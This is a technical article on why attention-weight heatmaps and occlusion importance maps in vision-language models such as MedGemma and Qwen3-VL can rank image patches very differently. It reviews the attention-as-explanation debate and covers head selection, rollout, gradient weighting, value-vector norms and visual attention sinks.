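# Rank Correlation Between Attention and Occlusion Importance in Vision-Language Models, and Why It Can Be Near Zero

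## What attention maps and occlusion tests each measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a chest X-ray, ask whether the heart is enlarged, and get the answer "yes". To show which part of the image produced that answer, people usually use a heatmap, a copy of the image with some regions coloured to mark them as important. Many heatmaps display attention weights, which are numbers the model computes while producing its answer. An occlusion map instead shows how much the answer changes when an investigator hides each piece of the image in turn.

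Attention maps and occlusion maps both score every piece of the image, so each ranks the pieces by importance. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared the two rankings in several medical VLMs and found correlations close to zero, although one might expect the rankings to be similar.

### From image to answer

MedGemma-4B, one of the models in that comparison, joins a language model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, to SigLIP, an image encoder of about 400 million parameters (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025). The software first resizes the X-ray to 896 × 896 pixels. The encoder then divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of squares, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 4,096 squares. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), averaging over neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16,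 and a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) gives the remaining 256 vectors the width that the language model requires. These 256 vectors are the visual tokens. Each one represents a region of 56 × 56 pixels, and in heatmap studies of this model, "patch" means one of these larger squares.

The model also receives the question as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own vector. Visual and text tokens are next to each other in the prompt, which is why Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the image a sequence of "soft tokens". They pass together through the language model's 34 layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary of about 262,000. It uses these scores to choose the next token.

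For a yes/no question only two of the scores matter, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a new kind of VLM heatmap, turns such a pair into a probability:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}.$$

When the model answers "yes", its answer margin $m$ is the score of that answer minus the score of the alternative. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at a margin of 2 the model's answer has a probability of 88%. The margin remains informative when the probability is close to 100%, where a fall in the margin from 8 to 6 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.75%.

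### Attention: a record of mixing

Attention is the operation by which one token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the architecture on which Gemma and most other language models rest, and defined it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

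The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values. A layer computes all three for every token by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The layer matches the query of the token receiving information against the key of the token supplying it, and the value is the content supplied.

Take a single reading token, for instance the last token of the prompt, with query $q$. The model computes the dot product of $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token available to it, divides by the square root of $d$, the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function:

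$$a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

The attention weights $a_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and training makes little progress when the softmax receives large scores. The sum covers text tokens as well as visual ones, so the weights on the 256 patches add up to less than 1.

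Each layer has several heads, which perform this operation in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs, projects the result and adds it to the token's vector, which then goes to the next layer. In a language model of this type, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token at the end of the prompt can attend to both the image and the question.

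An attention map shows the attention weights from a reading token to the 256 visual tokens, arranged as a 16 × 16 grid. Every head in every layer produces its own grid, so making a single map requires choosing among them or averaging. Attention maps are appealing because one run of the model produces all the weights, and the weights seem to show which parts of the image the model used. "Attention Is All You Need" lists as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and reports heads whose behaviour seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

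### Occlusion: an experiment on the input

Occlusion requires no access to the model's interior. The investigator covers one patch with a neutral fill, puts the same question again and compares the answers. *AnswerMap* traces the technique to Zeiler and Fergus, who published it for image-recognition networks in 2014. Sadanandan and Behzadan record the margin shift for the patch in row $r$ and column $c$:

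$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{orig}} - m_{\text{occluded}}.$$

If hiding a patch over the heart lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.5, the shift is 1.5, and the patch was supporting the answer. A negative shift means that the margin grew when the patch was hidden. A shift of zero means that the answer did not depend on the patch while the rest of the image was visible, but the patch may still hold evidence. Repeating the step for every patch gives the causal map and takes 256 further runs of the model for each image and question.

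An attention map records part of a model's computation, while an occlusion map records the effect of an intervention. An attention weight measures exactly how much of a value vector one head mixed into its output, but not what later layers did with the mixture. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore counts attention visualisation among methods that observe correlations in a trained model. These methods are good for generating hypotheses, which then need a causal test such as ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes. *AnswerMap* uses "routing" for what a cell of an attention map measures and "necessity" for what a cell of an occlusion map measures, and by these definitions the two need not match.

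### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap highlighting the heart for the enlarged-heart question would be reassuring, because a radiologist would look there too, "but reassurance is not evidence", as Sadanandan and Behzadan put it. The model might have said "yes" because such questions usually had that answer in its training data, and the heatmap could have looked the same.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual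 reasoning. A doctor is in a similar position if they would have double-checked a "yes" given without a heatmap, but don't because the heatmap agrees with the anatomy.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks sensible therefore tests only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the same is true of comparing heatmaps with human-made labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. If a model wrongly reports an enlarged heart because of a pacemaker, a faithful map highlights the pacemaker and would fail a comparison with a radiologist's outline of the heart.

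Testing faithfulness is harder, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary from task to task. Occlusion is one such proxy. If a heatmap shows which parts of the input matter, erasing those parts should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out, without endorsing it, the underlying assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails, and they consider it more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

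### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers first debated these questions for text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions. A single attention layer then weighted the words before the prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

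For the correlation, they used leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, which deletes one word and records the change in the output. They also used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. They measured agreement with attention using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to +1 and compares how many pairs of words two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30 on film reviews and reached 0.44 on the tasks with the highest agreement. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Leave-one-out and gradients generally agreed better with each other than attention did with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average.

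Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words and found that the output often hardly changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within a small tolerance. For one scathing film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the constructed one highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

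One of their own results complicates that conclusion. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processed each word separately, attention agreed much more closely with gradients, and τ on the baseball and hockey posts rose from around 0.1 to around 0.65. They suspected that a recurrent encoder blends the whole sentence into every position, so the weight at the position of "waste" is not a weight on that word alone. They also acknowledged that leave-one-out is not ground truth and that large numbers of irrelevant words may add noise to τ, though they doubted that noise alone explained the gap.

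Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, not the original words. In trained topic and review classifiers, they set one weight to zero, rescaled the others and recomputed the decision. Removing the largest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, which showed that the weights carried some information. Yet in 84 to 90% of cases in their main models, neither removal changed the decision. They suggested this might be because several sentences in a document were each enough to identify the right category. They next removed inputs in descending order of importance until the decision changed. Ordering by gradient often required fewer removals than ordering by attention, but in models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded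 that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a much milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title, *Attention is not Explanation*.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing and left them standing. Their quarrel was with the constructed weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, cut off from the part of the network that computes attention, so no trained model need ever produce them. And a second explanation that fits does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter offered four tests instead:

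- They froze attention to equal weights. On a news-classification task the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. A task on which attention is unnecessary cannot settle whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. On some data they varied a lot.
- They used the trained weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without context. On detecting diabetes in hospital records this network scored 0.753, against 0.699 with weights it learned for itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
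- They trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. Such models exist, but their weights diverged less than the hand-picked ones had suggested, and as guides for the simpler network on the diabetes task they scored only 0.503.

The guiding experiment is the best reason to think attention weights carry useful information, because arbitrary numbers would not help a second network that never saw the first one's internals. But it does not show that the weights rank the evidence behind a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter caution anyone looking for the one true, faithful explanation against relying on attention. For them, whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

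A reply, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), questioned why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention when other methods are designed to produce them. For images, part of the reason is that attention requires one run of the model, while occlusion requires 256. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to questions about images and found that, in many cases, removing the most attended regions *raised* the model's confidence in its answer. Those regions counted against the answer, but attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

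The 2019 numbers do not apply directly to VLMs. The BiLSTMs had one attention layer close to the decision, whereas MedGemma's language model has 34, each with several heads, applied to visual tokens that an encoder has already processed. The same comparison is still possible, because attention and occlusion both rank the same 256 patches for a given image and question. The usual measure of agreement for VLMs is the Spearman correlation, ρ, which is +1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other.

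## Turning attention weights into one score per patch

A rank correlation needs one attention score per patch, but a VLM produces many. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. Each head computes separate weights for every text token, so a question of 20 tokens gives 23,040 grids of weights over the same image. Investigators have to combine these grids into a single attention map, and two investigators who combine them differently can get different rankings from the same run of the model.

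### From many grids to one

The investigator first picks a reading token, the text token whose attention to the image will be used. Many pick the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's vector. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, used it to represent the full sentence. The last token is often not a meaningful word. In LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, it is the colon after the label that opens the assistant's turn. Other investigators use the words of the question as reading tokens, or the words of the answer as the model generates them.

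Layers and heads come next, and the simplest course is to average over all of them. The score of patch $i$ is then

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{|T|\,|\mathcal{L}|\,H}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{\ell\in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i},$$

where $T$ is the set of reading tokens, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, and $a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$ the weight that token $t$ gives to visual token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Some investigators also rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 over the image. Rescaling the finished map leaves the ranking alone. Rescaling each head's grid before averaging can change it, because a head that gives the image 1% of its attention then counts as much as one that gives it 80%.

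The investigator arranges the list of scores into a grid that matches the image patches. Many methods then clean up the grid. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced any score more than ten times as high as every neighbour's with the neighbours' average, on the reasoning that real evidence forms clusters and lone spikes are mostly noise, and then blurred the grid. Last, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Enlarging doesn't affect the comparison with occlusion if the comparison uses the 256 scores from before this step. Blurring does affect it, because a patch beside a strongly attended one moves up the ranking even though the model's attention to it hasn't changed.

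The same work shows how much the choice of layers matters. In the examples that Liu and colleagues plotted, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated it on small regions. They compared maps from different layers with boxes that people had drawn around the evidence, in questions about documents, receipts and photographs containing text. They used AUROC, the probability that a random patch inside the evidence outranks a random patch outside it, so guessing scores 50%. For Gemma 3 4B, the model underneath MedGemma-4B, averaging all layers gave 59.5%. The first half of the layers gave 56.5% and the second half 65.9%. Averaging only the 10% of layers that had done best on a small annotated sample gave 80.0%. Two investigators measuring the plausibility of this model's attention could therefore report either that it barely matches the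 evidence or that it matches it well, depending on which layers they averaged.

### Rollout and gradients

Averaging attention weights across layers does not account for how later layers build on earlier ones. If the word "heart" takes in information from a patch in one layer, and the last token takes in information from "heart" in the next, the patch's information reaches the last token even if that token never attended to the patch directly.

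*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traced a path of this kind in Claude Haiku 3.5, using text alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a", though nothing about the word itself explained why. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

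Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows such paths through the network. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, with a row for each token receiving information and a column for each token supplying it. Since a layer adds its output to the vector a token already has, rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for what the token keeps, and then multiplies the layers together:

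$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat A^{(N)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

The attention map is the row of $R$ for the reading token, restricted to the visual tokens. Suppose that in a two-layer model, the token "heart" gives a patch a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and the last token gives "heart" a weight of 0.6 in the second. With each weight halved, this path adds 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 to the patch's score, even if the last token gives the patch zero weight directly.

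Rollout thus adds the indirect routes through the text. But it still averages the heads, and it assumes an even split between old and new information, which may be far from what a given layer does. It also ignores the answer, so if a model gives similar probabilities to "yes" and "no", rollout produces the same map for both.

Gradient-times-attention makes the map depend on the answer. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_i$ measures how fast the answer margin $m$ rises as the weight on patch $i$ rises. Multiplying it by the weight and adding up over layers and heads gives

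$$g_i = \sum_{\ell,h} a_i^{(\ell,h)}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i^{(\ell,h)}}.$$

Each term estimates how far the margin would fall if that weight dropped to zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3 gives an estimated fall of 0.6. With a gradient of −3, the margin would rise by an estimated 0.6, so attention to that patch was working against the answer. Many versions keep only the positive terms and lose this distinction. The method needs one backward pass in addition to the forward pass, which is still far less computation than occlusion requires.

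The estimate has a flaw. Attention weights add up to 1, so one weight cannot drop to zero while the others stay put. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, a method for explaining single words of a VLM's output, derived a correction. If an investigator blocks a head's attention to a set of visual tokens $B$, the softmax shares out their weight among the remaining tokens, and the fall in the word's score is approximately

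$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in B} a_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j\in B} a_j}.$$

Here $G_j$ is the gradient for token $j$ and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all tokens. A token counts in favour of the word only if its gradient exceeds that average. When Wahba and colleagues actually blocked heads, the estimated and measured falls had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.999 for the median word in each of six VLMs. But they measured these falls right after the head's own layer, so the agreement does not cover how later layers alter the change.

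Their deletion tests hide the patches a map ranks highest. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard object dataset, multiplying attention by its gradient raised the damage score in all six models, though only from 1.19 to 1.29 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

### What changes with the reading token

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured the effect of these choices by comparing heads instead of finished maps. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and scored each of the 1,152 heads by how much attention it sent from the reading tokens to that picture. The 100 highest-scoring heads formed a set. They repeated this for every combination of two kinds of question (by position, such as "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?", or by content, such as "Find the truck."), three kinds of reading token (the last prompt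 token, the words of the question, or the generated answer), and two sources of pictures (comics or photographs), which gave 12 sets.

| What differs between two sets | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the random half of the data | 96 to 99 |
| Source of the pictures | 84 (range 78 to 91) |
| Kind of question | 55 (range 35 to 79) |
| Reading token | 49 (range 36 to 79) |

The last three rows give medians. Switching the reading token replaces about half of the heads, even with the same model and pictures. The sets are still related, since two sets drawn at random would share only about 9 heads.

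Kadir and Sonntag tested which sets of heads the model needed by blocking all 100 heads from attending to the image and asking a multiple-choice question about a photograph. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer dropped, then subtracted the drop for a photograph that showed none of the options. As controls, they used random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

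Blocking two of the sets, both chosen from the question words with questions about content, lowered the probability by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points. These drops were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets, which was close to zero. The drop was between −0.9 and 0.2 points for the four sets chosen from the last prompt token, and −0.2 points for the 100 heads that attended most to the image overall. A head can evidently attend strongly to the image without the answer depending on it.

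Kadir and Sonntag then blocked one of the two important sets of heads at only some text tokens. Blocking it only at the question and the answer options lowered the probability by 14.0 points, while blocking it only at the last token had no effect. In this model, those heads apparently carry the image information into the question, and the last token collects it from there. An attention map read from the last token would miss the first step, but occlusion would capture its effect, because hiding a patch removes its information no matter which token would have picked it up. This difference alone could make the two rankings differ.

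The question words are not the right place to read from in every model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the set chosen from the last token was as necessary as the others, with a fall of 22.3 points against 21.7 to 23.1. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the question words took in no significant image information in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kim, Kang and colleagues asked the model to name the main object in a photograph, cut off from the image every head that the answer could do without, and then blocked the remaining heads at one text token at a time. Letting image information reach only the label of the assistant's turn and the final colon preserved 97.7% of the answer's score. The two experiments differ in model and task, since LLaVA had no answer options to read, and it is hard to say which difference matters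 more. Anyone drawing a map for a new model has to test the reading token on that model.

### How averaging can bury the informative heads

Suppose one head out of 32 gives a weight of 0.30 to the patch over the heart and 0 to a patch in an empty corner. The other 31 heads each give 0.001 to the heart and 0.02 to the corner. Averaged over all 32 heads, the weights are 0.010 for the heart and 0.019 for the corner, so the corner ranks higher even though one head weighted the heart heavily.

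Kang and colleagues found something like this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the text described an object in the image, the average map was sparse and noisy, while a few heads marked the object neatly. To find these heads they first set aside any head that gave the image little attention in total (the threshold for this model was 0.24). They then measured how compact each remaining map was. They marked the patches above the map's own average, grouped touching patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

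$$H = -\sum_{n} p_n \log p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the share of marked patches in cluster $n$. A single cluster gives an entropy of 0, and scattered patches give a high one. Over 1,000 pairs of images and phrases, they counted how often each head was among the ten most compact.

Kang and colleagues could locate objects using only the three heads with the highest counts, which they call localization heads. They blurred the three heads' attention maps, added them and drew a box around the result. On one standard set of photographs, the box matched the human-drawn one in 86.5% of cases, without any extra training. Averaged over ten VLMs, a score for outlining the object fell from 67.1 with three heads to 65.4 with four and 58.9 with five. Since two extra heads can lower the score by eight points, averaging over a thousand heads is not a neutral way to summarize attention.

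Choosing the most compact heads separately for each image cut the share of correct boxes on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 87.2% to 67.4%, because a compact cluster of attention can be anywhere in the image. The heads have to be chosen based on their performance over many images, and even then, that performance is measured against human-drawn boxes.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested attention heads by intervening on them. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of a six-panel comic strip and looked for heads whose attention from the last prompt token moved to whichever panel the question named. They kept the top 100, which were concentrated in layers 20 to 28. Then they forced these heads to attend to one chosen panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. An AI judge matched the answer to the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. Forcing 100 random heads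 gave 14.6%, and forcing all 1,152 heads gave 0.9% because the model's output became incoherent.

Kadir and Sonntag question whether this result shows that attention in a few heads controls what the model describes, because the 14.6% comes from a single random set. In their own steering test, they forced the attention of a set of heads towards the picture that held the right answer, then towards a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did better than its random controls. The set whose removal did the most damage scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random sets. On a separate group of 11 pointing tasks, heads chosen by Gandikota and Bau's method scored 0.139, compared with 0.102 for a random set.

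The comic-strip result is too large to dismiss, and the difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Kadir and Sonntag also steered the heads very strongly, as the original code does, and a pilot with weaker steering suggested that several chosen sets would then outperform random ones. But it remains unclear how special the gaze heads are. Steering also shows only that heads can redirect an answer when someone overrides them, not whether the model relied on them in an ordinary run.

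Different methods also find different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared their list with the localization heads and with a third published set, and only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traces several steps in how a VLM processes a picture and concludes that the gaze heads belong only to the step that reads a panel's content. The top 100 gaze heads include 23 of the 32 heads that the study assigns to this step, 3 of the 18 it assigns to binding and to forming queries and keys, and none of its 16 language heads. A map made from gaze heads would therefore cover one stage of the computation, while hiding a patch disturbs every stage. Some models may not have such heads at all. The steering worked poorly in two LLaVA models and hardly at all in a small model called Bunny. Gandikota and Bau suspect this is because those models kept their image encoders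 frozen during training.

Kim and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether heads that attend to the image a lot also contribute a lot. Blocking one head at a time told them little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, probably because other heads made up for the loss. So they blocked a random 75% of the heads at once, 10,000 times per image, by replacing what those heads received from the image with averages from other images. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

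$$\hat\pi(x) = \sum_n \theta_n x_n + b.$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ was intact and 0 if it was blocked, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the answer, and the coefficient $\theta_n$ is the head's contribution. This method is called head attribution. The fit explained on average more than 77% of the variance in each of ten VLMs.

They found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended heavily to the image but contributed little. This is a problem for the plain average, which gives the most influence to the heads that attend most to the image. Wahba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other models and another method. Blocking heads chosen for their estimated effect clearly lowered the probability of the target word. Blocking the same number of heads chosen by total image attention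 had, on average, at most 37% of that effect. Selecting heads also improved their gradient-based heatmaps. The deletion score was 2.21 with selected heads, 1.76 with all heads that had a positive estimated effect, and 1.05 with random heads.

Kim and colleagues also made an attention map for LLaVA-1.5-7B that weighted each head by its measured contribution and each text token by how much blocking it degraded the answer. The map had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the contributions of individual visual tokens, which they measured by blocking random groups of those tokens. This suggests that attention weights can rank patches fairly well once the relevant heads and text tokens are known. Many highly attended tokens still contributed nothing, in part because some were attention sinks, which receive high attention regardless of the question.

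The 0.70 somewhat overstates how well attention matches the contributions. Kim and colleagues measured the contributions with only the important heads and text tokens connected to the image, and built the map from those same heads and tokens, so information travelling by other routes could not weaken the match. The map also takes thousands of runs and about 0.8 hours of GPU time per image, which is more compute than occlusion needs.

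### Attention to the evidence behind a wrong answer

Even a well-chosen attention map may not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the VLM had answered correctly, then compared each layer's attention to patches inside and outside the human-drawn evidence boxes. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes got much more attention, whether the answer was right or wrong. They call this pattern "seeing but not believing". In one of their examples, the deep layers attended to the right region, but the model made up a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because those words often appear together in its training text.

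An attention map and an occlusion map can disagree even when both are correct. If the wording of the question determines the answer, hiding the visual evidence hardly changes the margin, and the patches with the most attention rank somewhere in the middle by occlusion importance.

The word "seeing" goes a little beyond the data, because attention to a region does not prove that the model extracted the relevant fact from it. Liu and colleagues tested this further by darkening the parts of the image that got little deep-layer attention and asking the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. For the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, they used attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so the largest gain, 11.1 points for a LLaVA model, is not evidence about that model's own attention. The Qwen and Gemma models gained between 4.6 and 6.5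 points with attention from their own families. So at least sometimes, the attended region contained what the model needed to answer correctly, even though its first answer was wrong.

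## Why attention to a patch can differ from its contribution

Even with well-chosen heads, layers and reading tokens, an attention weight covers only one step from a patch to the answer. Before that step, the image encoder has already mixed information between patches. The head then multiplies the weight by a value vector, which may be long or close to zero. Later layers transform the result and often pass it through other text tokens before it reaches the answer. An occlusion test measures the effect of all these steps, so a patch can rank high on one map and low on the other even when both maps are correct.

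### Weight times value

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and sums the results. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.01 therefore adds a vector of length 0.006 to the output. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, which is more than 80 times as long, but an attention map ranks the first patch higher.

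Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the difference this makes in BERT, a text model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They wrote a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output projection. They then compared the weight with $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the vector that token $j$ actually adds.

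BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a special token at the end of each passage, but earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by comparing the separator's weight with the length of its transformed vector. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the Spearman correlation between them was −0.69, so separators with more weight tended to have shorter vectors, and the two largely cancelled out. This fits the idea that a head uses the separator when it has nothing to collect from the other tokens. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero, but putting a large weight on a tiny vector has almost the same effect.

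For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. In the average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was also only 22% of the mean, so multiplying by length would mostly reorder words that already had similar weights. The reordering wouldn't be random, because BERT's vectors were shorter for common words than for rare ones. Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a translation model to match German words with their English counterparts, and vector lengths gave more accurate matches than weights did.

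These figures come from text models, and image patches may behave differently from words. *Focus Matters* (2026) examined the 25% of visual tokens that received the least attention in VLMs. Their value vectors contributed more to the attention output than their small attention weights would suggest, though they did not dominate it.

Length is not the whole contribution either, because direction matters too. Suppose a head's output went straight to the final scores, and let $u$ be the direction in which a vector must point to raise "yes" relative to "no". Leaving aside the model's final rescaling, patch $i$ would change the answer margin by

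$$a_i\,(v_i \cdot u).$$

A long value vector at a right angle to $u$ would add nothing to the margin, and one pointing away from $u$ would lower it. Vector lengths are never negative, so a map based on them, like a map of attention weights, can't show which patches count against the answer. In a real model, later layers change the vector before it reaches the scores, so no single direction $u$ applies to every head.

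### Visual attention sinks

Language models give large attention weights to a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the start-of-text marker, commas and line breaks. These tokens are called attention sinks. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues found that VLMs treat some visual tokens the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches drew high attention whether the text token was "knife" or "cup", although they showed neither object.

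Kang and colleagues identified sinks without using attention weights at all. They noticed that the vectors of these visual tokens had enormous values in a few fixed positions, and that the start-of-text marker had enormous values in exactly the same positions. They defined a sink score for a token's vector $x$ with $n$ entries:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x[k]^2}}.$$

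Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of sink positions in the vector, which depends on the underlying language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it contains positions 1415 and 2533. A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20, meaning that the entry at one of these positions is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. The sinks appeared in the second layer and lasted until the final one.

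When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, performance hardly changed, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens instead. They also computed the length of the vector each visual token added to the text tokens, as in the BERT analysis. Sinks added much shorter vectors than other visual tokens did, despite their high attention weights. A sink patch therefore ranks near the top by attention but would probably rank low in an occlusion test. However, a handful of misplaced patches among 256 can have only a limited effect on a rank correlation.

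A sink is hard to identify from its position in the image. In PASCAL VOC photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all visual tokens. In COCO, another set of everyday photographs, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

Attention to a sink seems to serve a purpose, even if the sink's content doesn't. Kang and colleagues redistributed 60% of the attention on image and text sinks among the remaining visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved a little when they did this only in heads that gave most of their image attention to non-sink patches. For example, its score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a standard test of questions about photographs. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. Apparently, sinks let many heads place attention where it has little effect, and moving that attention to real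 content adds information to the text tokens that isn't useful there.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) supports this reading. Removing a visual sink shifted its attention to the sink in the text, not to the object in question. The attention map changed noticeably, but the answers stayed nearly the same, at least in the models with full attention.

A blank image can also reveal attention that doesn't depend on content. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) gave the VLM InstructBLIP an all-black image with the request "Please describe the image." Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total relevancy, and other meaningless images and requests gave a similar pattern. Since nothing in the image favours one token over another, the imbalance must come from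 the model.

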